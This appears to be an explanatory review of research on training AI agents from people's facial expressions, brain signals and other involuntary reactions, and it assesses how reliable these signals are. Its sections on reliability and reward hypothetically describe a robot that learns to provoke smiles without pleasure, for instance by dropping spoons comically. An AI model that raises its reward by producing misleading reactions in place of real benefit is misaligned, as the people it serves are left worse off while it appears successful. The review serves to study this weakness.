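# Human facial expressions and bodily signals as feedback for training AI agents: how reliable they are and whether they are universal

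## The idea and the chain of inference it depends on

An AI system can learn from people's reactions to it. It treats a smile, a frown, a quickened heartbeat or a brain response as evidence of how well it has done, in place of a score that somebody types in, and changes its behaviour to get more good reactions and fewer bad ones. Whether this works depends partly on engineering, but mostly on what people's faces and bodies reveal about their feelings, which psychologists have debated for decades, and on whether they reveal the same thing in everyone.

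A household robot with a camera could have software that records a success each time its owner smiles. If she smiles when the robot brings her coffee, it will bring coffee slightly more often, and if she doesn't smile when it stacks her loose papers, it will stack papers slightly less often. After some months, the robot would have habits that nobody wrote down for it. Those habits would suit her to the extent that her smiles showed whether she liked what the robot had just done.

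### How an agent learns from reward

Such a robot is trained by reinforcement learning, which *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The learner, called an *agent*, is a program or robot that chooses actions and learns from their results. At each step, the world is in some state (the owner is at her desk, her cup is empty), and the agent picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent chooses according to its *policy*, which gives each possible action in each state a probability. Training adjusts those probabilities so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

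"More reward" here means more over time. In the standard formulation, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, adapt to human reactions, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and it sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0.9, a smile ten steps away is worth about 35% of a smile now; with γ at 0.99, about 90%. A robot with a high γ can learn to vacuum noisily past an irritated owner because the clean floor brings smiles in the evening.

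The formula doesn't specify where the rewards come from. In chess or Go they come from the rules, but a kitchen has no such rules, so the designer has to supply the rewards. Designers often do this with a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how good people would find a behaviour. The agent receives that prediction as its reward. In the example of the smiling owner, a crude reward model could output 1 for a smile and 0 for anything else. It could also be a neural network that takes a few seconds of video as input and outputs a number.

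Cui and colleagues formalise the difficulty. In their version, the person has a reward function that is hidden from the agent, and the agent must maximise it. The agent receives only observations, such as frames of her face, and must infer the reward function from them. The probability of each observation depends on her reward function, on what the agent has just done, and on anything else in the room or in her that affects how she looks.

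### Why designers want reactions

To rate a robot's behavior, someone has to stop, think about what the robot just did and press a button, perhaps hundreds of times, and people tend to give fewer ratings as training goes on. People react to robots anyway, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner, whether or not the robot can learn from it. Cui and colleagues' main argument is that these reactions already exist, so using them puts no extra burden on the person. They expect reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching, and perhaps to be harder to interpret, and they present the method as a complement to ratings and demonstrations.

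A second attraction is that people react after experiencing the result, whereas an expert who scores a cake recipe on paper judges it before anyone has baked the cake. Silver and Sutton think that reward should come from consequences, because an agent trained on advance judgements can't discover anything that the judges underrate. In their example, the person who eats the cake reports whether it was tasty. A camera at the table would record the eater's reaction without anyone having to ask.

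The idea goes back at least to 2001, when Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* proposed machines whose reward is human happiness. In his talk *What is This Thing Called Love?*, the machines learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Cui and colleagues formulated the problem in general terms in 2020, and in 2025 Silver and Sutton listed pleasure and pain among the quantities that could serve as reward.

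### Reaction signals and approval signals

Silver and Sutton's list also includes "likes", the clicks that people give to posts online. A click differs from a wince, and the difference matters for all the later steps of the inference. A *reaction signal* is a facial, bodily or neural response that a person gives off without meaning to instruct the agent. An *approval signal* is a deliberate or counted sign of liking, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or continued use of a product.

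The two kinds of signal differ in the person's intention, not in the part of the body used. If the owner smiles at her robot to encourage it, her smile is an approval signal. The same person can drift from one kind to the other, because she may start to manage her expressions once she knows that the robot learns from them. Cui and colleagues list this among the risks of their method. In their experiment, the researchers told participants that they were recording their reactions, but not why.

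Ratings and involuntary expressions also go wrong in different ways. People can think before they give a rating, so they can mark down a pleasant answer they know is false or mark up a tedious reminder they needed. But they may also be polite or in a hurry. Politeness has less influence on an involuntary grimace, but the person has no chance to think before making it.

How much must be inferred from heart rate depends on how it is used. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a health assistant partly for the user's resting heart rate, as a measure of fitness, which is what the user asked for. A robot that treats a sudden jump in heart rate as a sign of alarm uses the same sensor but relies on a much longer chain of inference.

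### Four links

For the smiling owner, that inference has four steps, and each has to hold.

1. **Value to feeling.** What the owner values affects what she feels at the moment.
2. **Feeling to face or body.** What she feels produces a visible or measurable change.
3. **Change to reading.** A machine detects the change and classifies it correctly.
4. **Reading to policy.** The classification becomes a reward, and the reward moves the policy towards what she values.

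The step from value to feeling may well be the weakest, although it looks the safest. A robot's owner grimaces when it reminds her to take a bitter medicine, even though she wants the reminder, and smiles when it keeps bringing her cake, which she might later regret. Experimenters can create a link between the two. Cui and colleagues paid their observers in proportion to what the agent earned, which gave them a reason to be glad when it did well, but a household has no such payment scheme.

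People don't always show their feelings on their faces, and their faces can move for reasons other than feelings. A contented person reading a book may show nothing. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

The machine then has to read the expression and work out what the person was reacting to. People react after a variable delay, or before an event they see coming. In a real house, the owner may be smiling at her phone rather than at anything the machine did. Software that identified every smile would still reward the wrong action if it matched a smile to the wrong event.

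Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research has conflated facial expressions with other people's interpretations of them, because so many people think of a face as a direct readout of emotion. They separate three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer the feeling behind them, and how others respond to the look of a face whatever the feeling behind it. The distinction also applies to machines. A program trained on strangers' labels for photographs learns what strangers would call a face. It could match their answers every time and still be wrong about what the person in the picture felt.

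In the last step, the agent adjusts its policy to raise the reward, regardless of how the owner feels. A change that makes the owner smile without pleasure raises the reward just as well as one that pleases them.

### Reliability, specificity and base rates

The robot has to infer a feeling from a smile. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls this a reverse inference and sets four conditions that the evidence must meet to justify it. *Reliability* is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present. *Specificity* is how rarely it appears when the emotion is absent. *Generalisability* is whether both measures hold up across different people and situations. *Validity* requires independent evidence that the person was in the supposed state, which, according to the paper, studies almost never address.

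Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from evidence back to its cause, shows how the figures combine:

P(pleased | smile) = P(smile | pleased) × P(pleased) ÷ P(smile)

The vertical bar means "given". P(smile) is the probability of a smile whether or not the person is pleased, so it equals P(smile | pleased) × P(pleased) + P(smile | not pleased) × P(not pleased).

In an invented example, the owner smiles in 60% of the moments when she is pleased and in 30% of the moments when she isn't, so reliability is 60% and specificity is 70%. If she is pleased in 50 out of 100 moments, she smiles in 30 of those and in 15 of the other 50. She is pleased in 30 of the 45 moments when she smiles, so a smile means a 67% chance that she is pleased. If she is pleased in only 20 out of 100 moments, she smiles in 12 of those and in 24 of the other 80, and the chance drops to 33%, even though reliability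 and specificity are unchanged.

| Invented example | Half of moments pleased | One in five pleased |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pleasure before looking | 50% | 20% |
| Chance after a smile | 67% | 33% |
| Chance after no smile | 36% | 13% |

A new robot that gets most things wrong belongs in the right-hand column, where two in three smiles do not reflect pleasure. If it improves, it moves towards the left-hand column, so the same smile should count for more in the second year than in the first. A fixed training reward of one point per smile does not account for this change.

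Sixty per cent is a generous estimate. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a meta-analysis in which the expected face appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, averaged over six emotions. A smile could still be useful evidence at that rate, because its value depends on how much more often the owner smiles when she is pleased than when she isn't. If she smiled in 22% of pleased moments and 11% of others, then in the first case a smile would still mean a 67% chance that she was pleased. But the robot would learn nothing from most of her pleased moments, because she wouldn't smile. The calculation also needs both rates, and Barrett and colleagues rate specificity, which would give the second, as "unknown" for the spontaneous expressions of adults.

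Errors at the other steps reduce the ratio. Suppose the robot's camera catches 90% of smiles and reports a smile in 10% of the moments without one. The robot then reports smiles in 58% of the owner's pleased moments and 34% of the rest, and the chance that she is pleased when it reports one falls from 67% to 63%. Suppose also that, on reflection, she would endorse what the robot did in 80% of her pleased moments and 30% of the others. Before the camera reports anything, the chance that she would endorse the robot's latest act is 55%. A reported smile raises that chance to 62%, a gain of only seven points even though every step in the chain works fairly well.

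### Why the rates have to hold across people and situations

An agent learns from many smiles, however, so it can overcome noise alone by collecting more data. A policy that pleases the owner in half of all moments earns 45 smiles per hundred moments, and one that pleases her in a fifth earns 36, so the better policy still scores higher. On these figures, if the moments are independent, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 240 moments of each policy. A robot that lives in the house can collect that many fairly soon.

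If the robot's behavior changes the smile rates themselves, more data can make the agent more confident in the wrong policy. The comparison between 45 and 36 assumed that she smiles in 60% of pleased moments and 30% of others whatever the robot does. But a robot that keeps dropping spoons in a comical way might also get a smile in 60% of the moments that don't please her. It would then earn 60 smiles per hundred moments, more than the useful robot, while pleasing her in only a fifth of them.

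The link between smiling and pleasure also differs from person to person. Suppose the owner's husband smiles in 30% of his pleased moments and 20% of his other moments. Turning one of her bad moments into a good one adds 0.3 of a smile on average, while doing the same for him adds 0.1. An agent that adds up the household's smiles will give her pleasure three times the weight of his, though he may care just as much. A guest who politely smiles at everything gives the robot no information about what pleases her. An agent that applies a single rule to everybody would learn to embarrass someone who smiles mainly when embarrassed, because that person's smile is evidence against pleasure.

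One remedy is to learn a separate mapping from reactions to reward for each person. Cui and colleagues don't assume that a mapping carries over fully from one individual to another, and they warn that it may work worse for groups underrepresented in the training data. They guess that a single mapping would be useful for people in general, but that training on particular users would work better.

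## Training agents from facial reactions

Researchers have used people's facial reactions to train agents since at least 2007, mostly in simple games and simulations. The best-known systems date from 2016 to 2020 and used small neural networks, so they are a poor guide to how accurately software could read a face today. Their designs are still relevant because any later system has to go through the same steps to turn a camera image into a change in the agent's behaviour.

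### From video to policy

The steps are easiest to follow in EMPATHIC, a system that Cui and colleagues built in 2020. A camera running at 30 frames a second films a person watching the agent. In each frame, an existing program called OpenFace estimates the position and angle of the head and looks for *action units*, which are visible facial muscle movements numbered in the Facial Action Coding System. Psychologists use this catalogue to describe faces without naming emotions. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile, and unit 4 lowers the brows. For most units, OpenFace outputs both whether the movement is present and how strong it is.

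A single frame can't show a nod, so EMPATHIC also tracks changes in head pose over the last 50 frames and calculates how fast the head is moving back and forth. It then merges neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each feature so that brief movements such as an eyebrow twitch aren't lost. The network's input is a window of 13 merged frames, starting with the one in which something happened to the agent, so the system has to wait for the reaction before it can judge the event.

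The network uses that window to predict the reward the agent has just earned, giving a probability for each possible reward. The last step is to update the policy. The simplest way is to pass the predicted reward to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. EMPATHIC instead uses the prediction to revise a set of guesses about what the person wants, and the agent plans according to the best guess.

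Other systems differ mainly in how they convert facial movements into numerical feedback. A designer can assign a value to each emotion in advance. If the trainer also gives feedback by pressing buttons, software can learn which expressions accompany which presses. Software can also learn which expressions accompany events whose value the researchers already know, as EMPATHIC does.

### A fixed value for each emotion

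Fixing the values in advance needs no data on how people react. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Joost Broekens did this in 2007, with nine stickers on the trainer's face to help the software recognise expressions. His robot learned faster than one trained only on the task's ordinary reward.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) put a small robot car in a physical maze and pointed a camera at the person watching it. A neural network sorted the person's expression into one of eight categories, without the use of stickers. The car received a reward of +1 for a happy face and −1 for anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness.

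The classifier got the sign of the feedback wrong about 15% of the time, and the car still learned to navigate. An action that should receive +1 every time still receives 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. But the 15% includes only misread expressions. A trainer who laughs when the car hits a wall rewards the crash even if the classifier reads every expression correctly.

The algorithm doesn't rely on faces alone, either. For each action a in state s it keeps two estimates: Q(s, a), the total reward it expects from the maze itself, and H(s, a), the feedback it expects from the person. It picks the action with the highest value of

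αQ(s, a) + βH(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but β shrinks by 0.01% at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. The person's face therefore guides early exploration, and its influence gradually fades. This is sensible protection against misread faces, but it makes it unclear whether the car could have learned the maze from faces alone. The evidence for the car is a video, and the measured comparisons in the paper all use simulated trainers.

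### Predicting the trainer's button presses

A trainer who presses buttons gives the software something to check faces against. A popular framework for button training is TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in the late 2000s. A person watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval, worth +1 and −1. In its standard form, TAMER learns a function

R(s, a) = w · Φ(s, a)

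which predicts the person's feedback for action a in state s. Φ(s, a) is a list of features, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, and w is a list of weights. After each piece of feedback, the weights move in proportion to the error h − R(s, a), where h is the feedback that the person actually gave. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

People press the feedback button a little late, when the agent is already on a later step. TAMER therefore uses a probability curve for human reaction times to spread each press over several recent steps. Suppose the curve gives a 10% chance that a press refers to the current step, 60% that it refers to the step before and 30% to the one before that. One approving press then adds 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the labels of those steps. The agent will often credit the wrong step for a single press, but over many presses the action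 that people are responding to gets the most credit.

Li and colleagues studied whether facial expressions could replace keypresses as feedback for training an agent. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. The researchers filmed everyone and kept the data from 498 participants. They told two of the four groups that happy and sad faces would count as reward in addition to keypresses, and they gave two groups a leaderboard with the scores of friends and relatives training agents in the same room. The agents actually learned only from keypresses, because the researchers couldn't read faces accurately enough in real time in a museum.

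They then trained a neural network to predict whether each keypress was positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it. They tested it on people whose videos it hadn't trained on. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Accuracy of the network | Told that only keys count | Told that faces count too |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

People who thought their facial expressions counted moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues attributed to exaggeration. The leaderboard increased activity across almost the whole face. The best figure, 78%, therefore comes from people who were performing for the camera while competing against their families. The figure was 66% for the people most like ordinary robot owners, who had no reason to exaggerate their expressions.

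Agents learned from faces only in a simulation, in which the researchers replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each keypress with the network's prediction. The game awards 100 points for finishing a level. For the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, the agent scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when it received the correct sign of every keypress. For the other three groups, it did only a little better than with random feedback.

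The replay also left out much of the difficulty of a live session. The software analyzed faces only when someone had pressed a key, so it never had to detect whether the person was reacting to Mario at all. The situations came from the original sessions, so the replay included no facial reactions to the face-trained agent's mistakes.

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had an agent learn live from a user's face, though they tested only one person. The task, which came from work on prosthetic arms, was to pick the right grip for an object on a screen. The user could push a button that gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. From these pushes, the agent learned how much future reward to expect after each position of the user's eyebrows and mouth. When every trial brought a new object, it needed 137.4 pushes on average over 15 trials, compared with 623.6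 for an agent that couldn't see the face.

The agent's only input was the user's face, so it learned to try one grip after another until the user looked approving, rather than learning which grip fits which object. This saves effort only if the user responds visibly to each attempt, and the one user in the experiment was well trained and had been told to be as expressive as possible. The comparison also favored this agent, because the other agent knew each object only by an identifying number and couldn't apply what it learned about one object to another. In the easier settings, with only two grips, the agent without facial input did better.

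### Learning from events of known value

Cui and colleagues removed the buttons and the instruction to be expressive. In their training task, Robotaxi, a simulated bus moves on an 8×8 grid. It earns +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. The 17 observers had an average age of 20 and were mostly computer science students. They started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips according to what the bus earned.

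Participants first drove the bus themselves to learn the rules. A policy then steered it at random towards passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, sometimes changing target halfway, because the researchers thought surprises would bring more reactions.

Since the researchers knew what each event was worth, they could label the video that went with it. The network learns to predict the label by making the following loss as small as possible:

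L = −y · log p − λ₁ y′ · log p′ + λ₂ ‖a − o‖

Here y marks the reward the bus received, and p contains the network's probabilities for the three rewards, so −y · log p is large when the network gave the true reward a low probability. The part with y′ and p′ repeats the calculation with −1 and −5 merged into a single "bad" class. Without it, mistaking −5 for +6 would add no more to the loss than mistaking −5 for −1.

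The remaining part concerns gestures. Two of the researchers marked the smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, headshakes and eye-rolls in the videos, and the network has to reproduce these marks, a, with an extra output, o. This gives it more to learn from in a small dataset. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts, and the best values the researchers found were 2 and 1.

The test was to go through a recording of someone's reactions and rank passengers, roadblocks and parked cars by value. The score is Kendall's tau, which compares a ranking with the correct one pair by pair:

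τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Three objects make three pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one scores −1. A ranking with one wrong pair scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Random rankings average 0.

Six of the researchers tried this themselves, on videos with coloured masks hiding what the objects were. They averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The best scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and the worst scored −0.18. Only the best score was significantly better than chance after a correction for testing six people. So the faces carried some information about the rewards, but most of these researchers could infer little from them, even though they had designed the experiment.

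The network beat chance on episodes that the researchers had held back from training (p = 0.0024, so random ranking would do this well about once in 400 tries). The result was weaker without the gesture marks (p = 0.0207). But the held-back episodes came from the same 17 people whose faces the network had trained on.

The gesture marks also suggest that fixing the value of a smile in advance is risky. The observers smiled often, but their smiles were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. Frowns and nods were better indicators. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may be specific to their task.

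### Updating a belief about rewards

In live use, the agent doesn't know what passengers, roadblocks and parked cars are worth to the person watching. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects. The agent gives each assignment a probability, one sixth at the start, and revises it after every event:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

In this formula, m is one of the six assignments, q is the object the bus has just run into, x is the person's reaction, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each assignment, the agent takes the reward that the assignment gives to that object and multiplies the assignment's probability by the network's probability for that reward. It then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1.

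In an invented example, the bus picks up a passenger, and the network uses the observer's face to give probabilities of 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. The two assignments in which a passenger is worth +6 rise from 17% to 25% each. Then the bus hits a roadblock, and the network gives 20% to +6, 50% to −1 and 30% to −5. The correct assignment, in which a passenger is worth +6 and a roadblock −1, rises to 36%, although the network gave no value more than 50% in either reading. The agent drives as if the most probable assignment were true.

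A constant smile can cause this method to learn the wrong rewards. If an observer is amused throughout and smiles at every event, the network will classify each smile as a probable +6. The highest-ranked assignment will then be the one that gives +6 to whatever the bus has run into most often. The bus will seek out more of it, and each new smile will reinforce the error.

Cui and colleagues tried live learning with ten new people, for one episode each. In nine of the ten sessions, the agent earned more than a random policy would. In seven, it ended up giving the most probability to an assignment that leads to the best driving, but it settled firmly on assignments that put passengers first in only three. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited unpaid friends, ran the tests at home and did not let participants drive the bus beforehand. They suspect that this made the results worse.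 It could also have made them better, if people are more expressive at home among friends.

The mapping was also tested outside the game. Fourteen of the original observers watched a robot arm that put things into a recycling bin and earned +2 for each can and −1 for anything else. The network was adapted to tell only good from bad. Averaging its output over each whole movement and then over all the observers gave a ranking of eight movements that agreed with the true ranking at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034). That is a good result for a task on which the network had never trained, though eight movements are very few. Averaging over people must also have helped, and a robot with one owner can't do that.

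### Predicting the reaction in advance

EMPATHIC's network takes only the person's reactions as input, not the agent or its task. It could therefore be transferred from a bus to a robot arm, but somebody has to watch everything the agent learns from. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which applies a similar idea to language models, acknowledges the same limitation. In every round of training, people have to see the new responses so that the system can record their mouse and eye movements.

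A reward model can avoid this by predicting a person's reaction from what they see. Once trained, it can reward an agent without anyone watching. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, did this for sketches of cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things. They showed 28 people a total of 334 sketches by an existing drawing program, Sketch RNN, on a web page and filmed their faces. One network learned to predict people's expressions from the numerical code behind each sketch. Another learned to adjust the code so that the sketch would cause more amusement and contentment and less sadness and concentration.

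Between 63 and 69 reactions for each type of drawing were enough to improve the sketches. In a blind comparison, 79 people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times (62% to 38%). This is better evidence than a count of smiles, because people deliberately judging the drawings favored the changes that the smiles produced.

Some of the smiles had nothing to do with the quality of the drawings. People also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the webcam. These smiles probably did little harm, since people would have smiled this way at good and bad sketches alike. As people saw more sketches, their faces showed more sadness and less concentration, so the same expression could mean something different at the end of a session than at the beginning.

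At Microsoft, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, used predicted smiles to steer a simulated car. Five people explored a virtual maze for about 11 minutes each, and a network learned to predict from the view ahead how likely they were to smile. The researchers then took a policy that imitated a human driver and changed its choices. At each step the car took the steering angle a with the highest value of

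f(x, a) + 6h(x, a)

where x is the view, f is how strongly the imitating policy favours that angle, and h is the predicted smile.

With the smiles, the car drove for an average of 80 seconds before a collision, compared with 53 without them, and covered 46% more ground per run. Zadok and colleagues describe this as better exploration. But the car covered slightly less ground per second with the smiles (13.3 square metres, compared with 13.8), so it covered more ground overall because it drove for longer before crashing. Perhaps drivers smile more when the way ahead is clear, and the network had learned to recognise a clear road. That would be useful for driving, but it would not show whether anyone liked how the car drove, since nobody was watching it.

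### Matching a reaction to its cause

In Robotaxi, people's reactions typically began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. A household robot may do a dozen things in six seconds, so its owner's frown could be a reaction to any of them.

Matching reactions to the wrong events can cancel the benefit of feedback. Arakawa and colleagues tested this in a maze task with simulated trainers. An agent that simply added feedback to the ordinary reward learned faster than one without feedback when the feedback was immediate, but not when it arrived up to two steps late. Their own algorithm, which like TAMER spreads feedback over recent steps, kept its advantage even when given the wrong delay probabilities.

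However, TAMER's curve divides the credit for every reaction among the agent's own steps, even when the trainer is reacting to something else, such as a phone. This hardly mattered in these experiments, because people sat in front of a screen and had little to attend to except the agent. Li and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both say that a real setting would be harder, because people would also react to other things.

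Even with attentive observers, Cui and colleagues could learn only from fairly rare and distinct events. When they tried to predict from the face how good each move of the bus was, whether or not it hit anything, their models did no better than one that always gave the average answer. The researchers think this is because two consecutive moves produce almost the same video but can have very different values. This would be a serious obstacle for many household jobs, because a robot folding a shirt or tidying a room makes hundreds of small choices, and people's faces don't change at each one.

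The tasks were also small enough that weak evidence could suffice. EMPATHIC had to choose among six assignments, and a few dozen vague reactions can be enough to pick one. Ten kinds of object could be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders. A designer could reduce that number by assuming that similar objects have similar values, but then much of the information about those values would come from the assumption instead of from people's faces.

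### Detecting robot errors, and a commercial claim

Much of the work on faces from 2025 and 2026 asks for less than a reward. It asks only whether the robot has just made a mistake. (Training on reactions continues with other signals: the researchers behind *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on brain responses.)

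*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that tracks its partner's facial action units and speech. If the partner's face suggests an error for more than half of a four-second window, and the robot is moving or has moved in the previous three seconds, it stops and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says yes, the software temporarily becomes less sensitive.

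In a study with 28 people, this robot detected errors faster than one that waited for people to report them, and people rated it more highly as a teammate. It worked on a packing task as well as on assembly, although its face model had trained only on assembly. Asking the person is a good way to handle the problem of matching a reaction to its cause, because a misread face causes a short pause rather than a wrong lesson. But having to answer takes away part of the original appeal of using facial reactions. The robot also learned no new policy from the reactions, and the researchers had programmed its recovery from errors in advance.

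Reactions were much harder to interpret in conversation. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, recorded 240 conversations between 40 people and a robot that explained recipes. The script made the robot interrupt, say too much, say too little or make irrelevant comments. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they had noticed a mistake, and they reported one in 27% of cases. The researchers' models could identify those exchanges from the videos barely better than chance.

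The same approach did recognise confusion in short internet clips of people who looked obviously confused. Human raters who watched the robot conversations found only about half of the mistakes. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. If so, better software won't help much, because the video contains no reaction to detect. People may also react more to a dropped pipe than to an irrelevant remark about a recipe, which would help explain why results were better with the robot arm.

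Other groups are trying to get better data. The ERR@HRI competitions provide shared recordings so that researchers can compare their error detectors. The 2024 edition used 89 sessions in which 23 people talked to a robot well-being coach. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) used conversations with two kinds of robot in five settings, and *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) added two more datasets to help find detectors that generalise. *RFM-HRI* (2026) points out that tasks such as planning a trip are very different from urgent physical work, and provides recordings of people's reactions when a medical robot fails to fetch an item.

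In *Why the face?* (2025), researchers fitted bystanders with NeckFace, a sensor that reconstructs the face in three dimensions. Models trained on its data detected errors 12–15% more accurately than models trained directly on video frames. But each person has to wear the device and go through a calibration round, which would be hard to arrange for people who just happen to be near a robot.

*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, cites earlier findings that people's reactions change as they get used to a robot and as errors pile up. A mapping learned from a person's reactions in the first week might therefore be wrong for that same person by the second month.

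In 2024, Hume AI, a New York company, launched a voice assistant called the Empathic Voice Interface, which it described as trained on human reactions to favour expressions of happiness and satisfaction. By 2025 it was selling the interface to developers alongside Octave, a text-to-speech program, and tools that measure expressions in faces and voices. A product description can't establish how much the reactions improved the assistant. That would require comparing it with the same assistant trained without them, using a measure other than how happy users sounded.

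## Training agents from brain, heart, skin and gaze signals

Janssens and colleagues concluded from their recipe conversations that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it on their faces, but the rest of the body may still react. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the brain's response to an error, a light sensor on a fingertip can detect a weaker pulse, and a webcam can track the eyes. Researchers have trained agents on several of these signals, though mostly in simulations.

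### Brain responses to mistakes

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp. When many neurons with the same orientation respond to an event at once, they produce a wave that electrodes can time to the millisecond. An *error-related potential* is the wave that follows when a person perceives a mistake, including one made by a machine. It is involuntary and usually appears within about half a second.

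The wave is hard to find in a single recording, because other brain activity, blinks and muscle movements also produce voltages. Neuroscientists usually average over many repetitions, but that is too slow for an agent that needs feedback on whether its latest action looked wrong. Researchers therefore train a *decoder*, a classifier that takes a second or two of EEG and outputs the probability p that the person has just perceived an error.

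The simplest reward is a binary penalty: the agent loses a point whenever p, the decoder's estimated probability of an error, exceeds a threshold such as 50%. In a hypothetical example, the decoder detects 80% of errors and raises a false alarm after 20% of correct actions. A robot that gets 10 of 100 actions wrong then receives 8 correct penalties and 18 false ones. It can still learn, because it loses an average of 0.8 points for a wrong action and only 0.2 for a right one. But it needs many repetitions, and a person wearing electrodes on their head has to watch them.

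### A robot arm trained on recorded brain responses

A binary penalty treats a probability of 51% like one of 99%. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Suzie Kim, Hye-Bin Shin and Seong-Whan Lee used the probability itself. Their reward for each action is

r = 1 − p

so an action that the decoder considers 90% likely to have looked wrong earns 0.1, and one at 10% earns 0.9. The agent multiplies this by a weight and adds it to an ordinary reward for finishing the task, with a penalty for collisions.

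The agent controlled a simulated arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting the groceries around it. The EEG came from existing recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot behave unexpectedly. For each person, the researchers trained the decoder on the other 11 people's recordings. It was right 70–90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some.

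The researchers compared this arm with one that received only the ordinary reward and another that also earned hand-designed points for staying close to a good path.

| Attempts that succeeded | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With decoded EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| With hand-designed points | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The 12 people whose EEG was recorded had never seen this arm. The researchers replayed old recordings during training, and they don't explain how they chose which recording to play after each movement. If the software played recordings of errors when the arm did something wrong, the researchers had defined "wrong" themselves, and the EEG only added realistic noise. If it played the recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward contained no information about the arm's behaviour, and something else must explain the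 improvement. Training an arm on random numbers with the same average would help to settle this, but the study didn't include that comparison. It therefore gives little evidence that brain responses can teach a robot what people want.

In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same recordings with a reward of 0.5 − p, which penalized the agent for probable errors. Success rose from 22% without EEG to 37% when the EEG reward had a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. They suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious, since at 0.5 it had the fewest collisions but rarely finished the task. The results varied so widely that the best weight is uncertain. In the earlier study, the highest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best.

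Timing would be harder in live use. The people who made the recordings knew when each robot action happened, so they could select the right section of EEG. But someone who is only watching may notice an error some time after it happens. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) dealt with this by having participants press a button when they saw a wrong movement and aligning the EEG with the press. In a household, this would make the EEG unnecessary, because the button press would already provide the feedback.

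### Predicting a driver's brain response

As with smiles, a network can learn to predict the brain's response from the scene, so nobody has to wear electrodes while the agent trains. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded EEG from people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. One task was to follow a car that braked without warning every few seconds. The researchers recruited 32 people but excluded 12 for motion sickness or lack of engagement.

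Braking by the car ahead triggered a P3, a positive brain wave that peaks 300–500 milliseconds after an event. The wave was stronger when participants had to brake themselves than when software braked for them. A small network learned to predict from images of the road whether the wave would be strong, with 82% accuracy. Its output, between 0 and 1, became a penalty for a simulated self-driving car. The car also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing still, and gained points for keeping a good distance.

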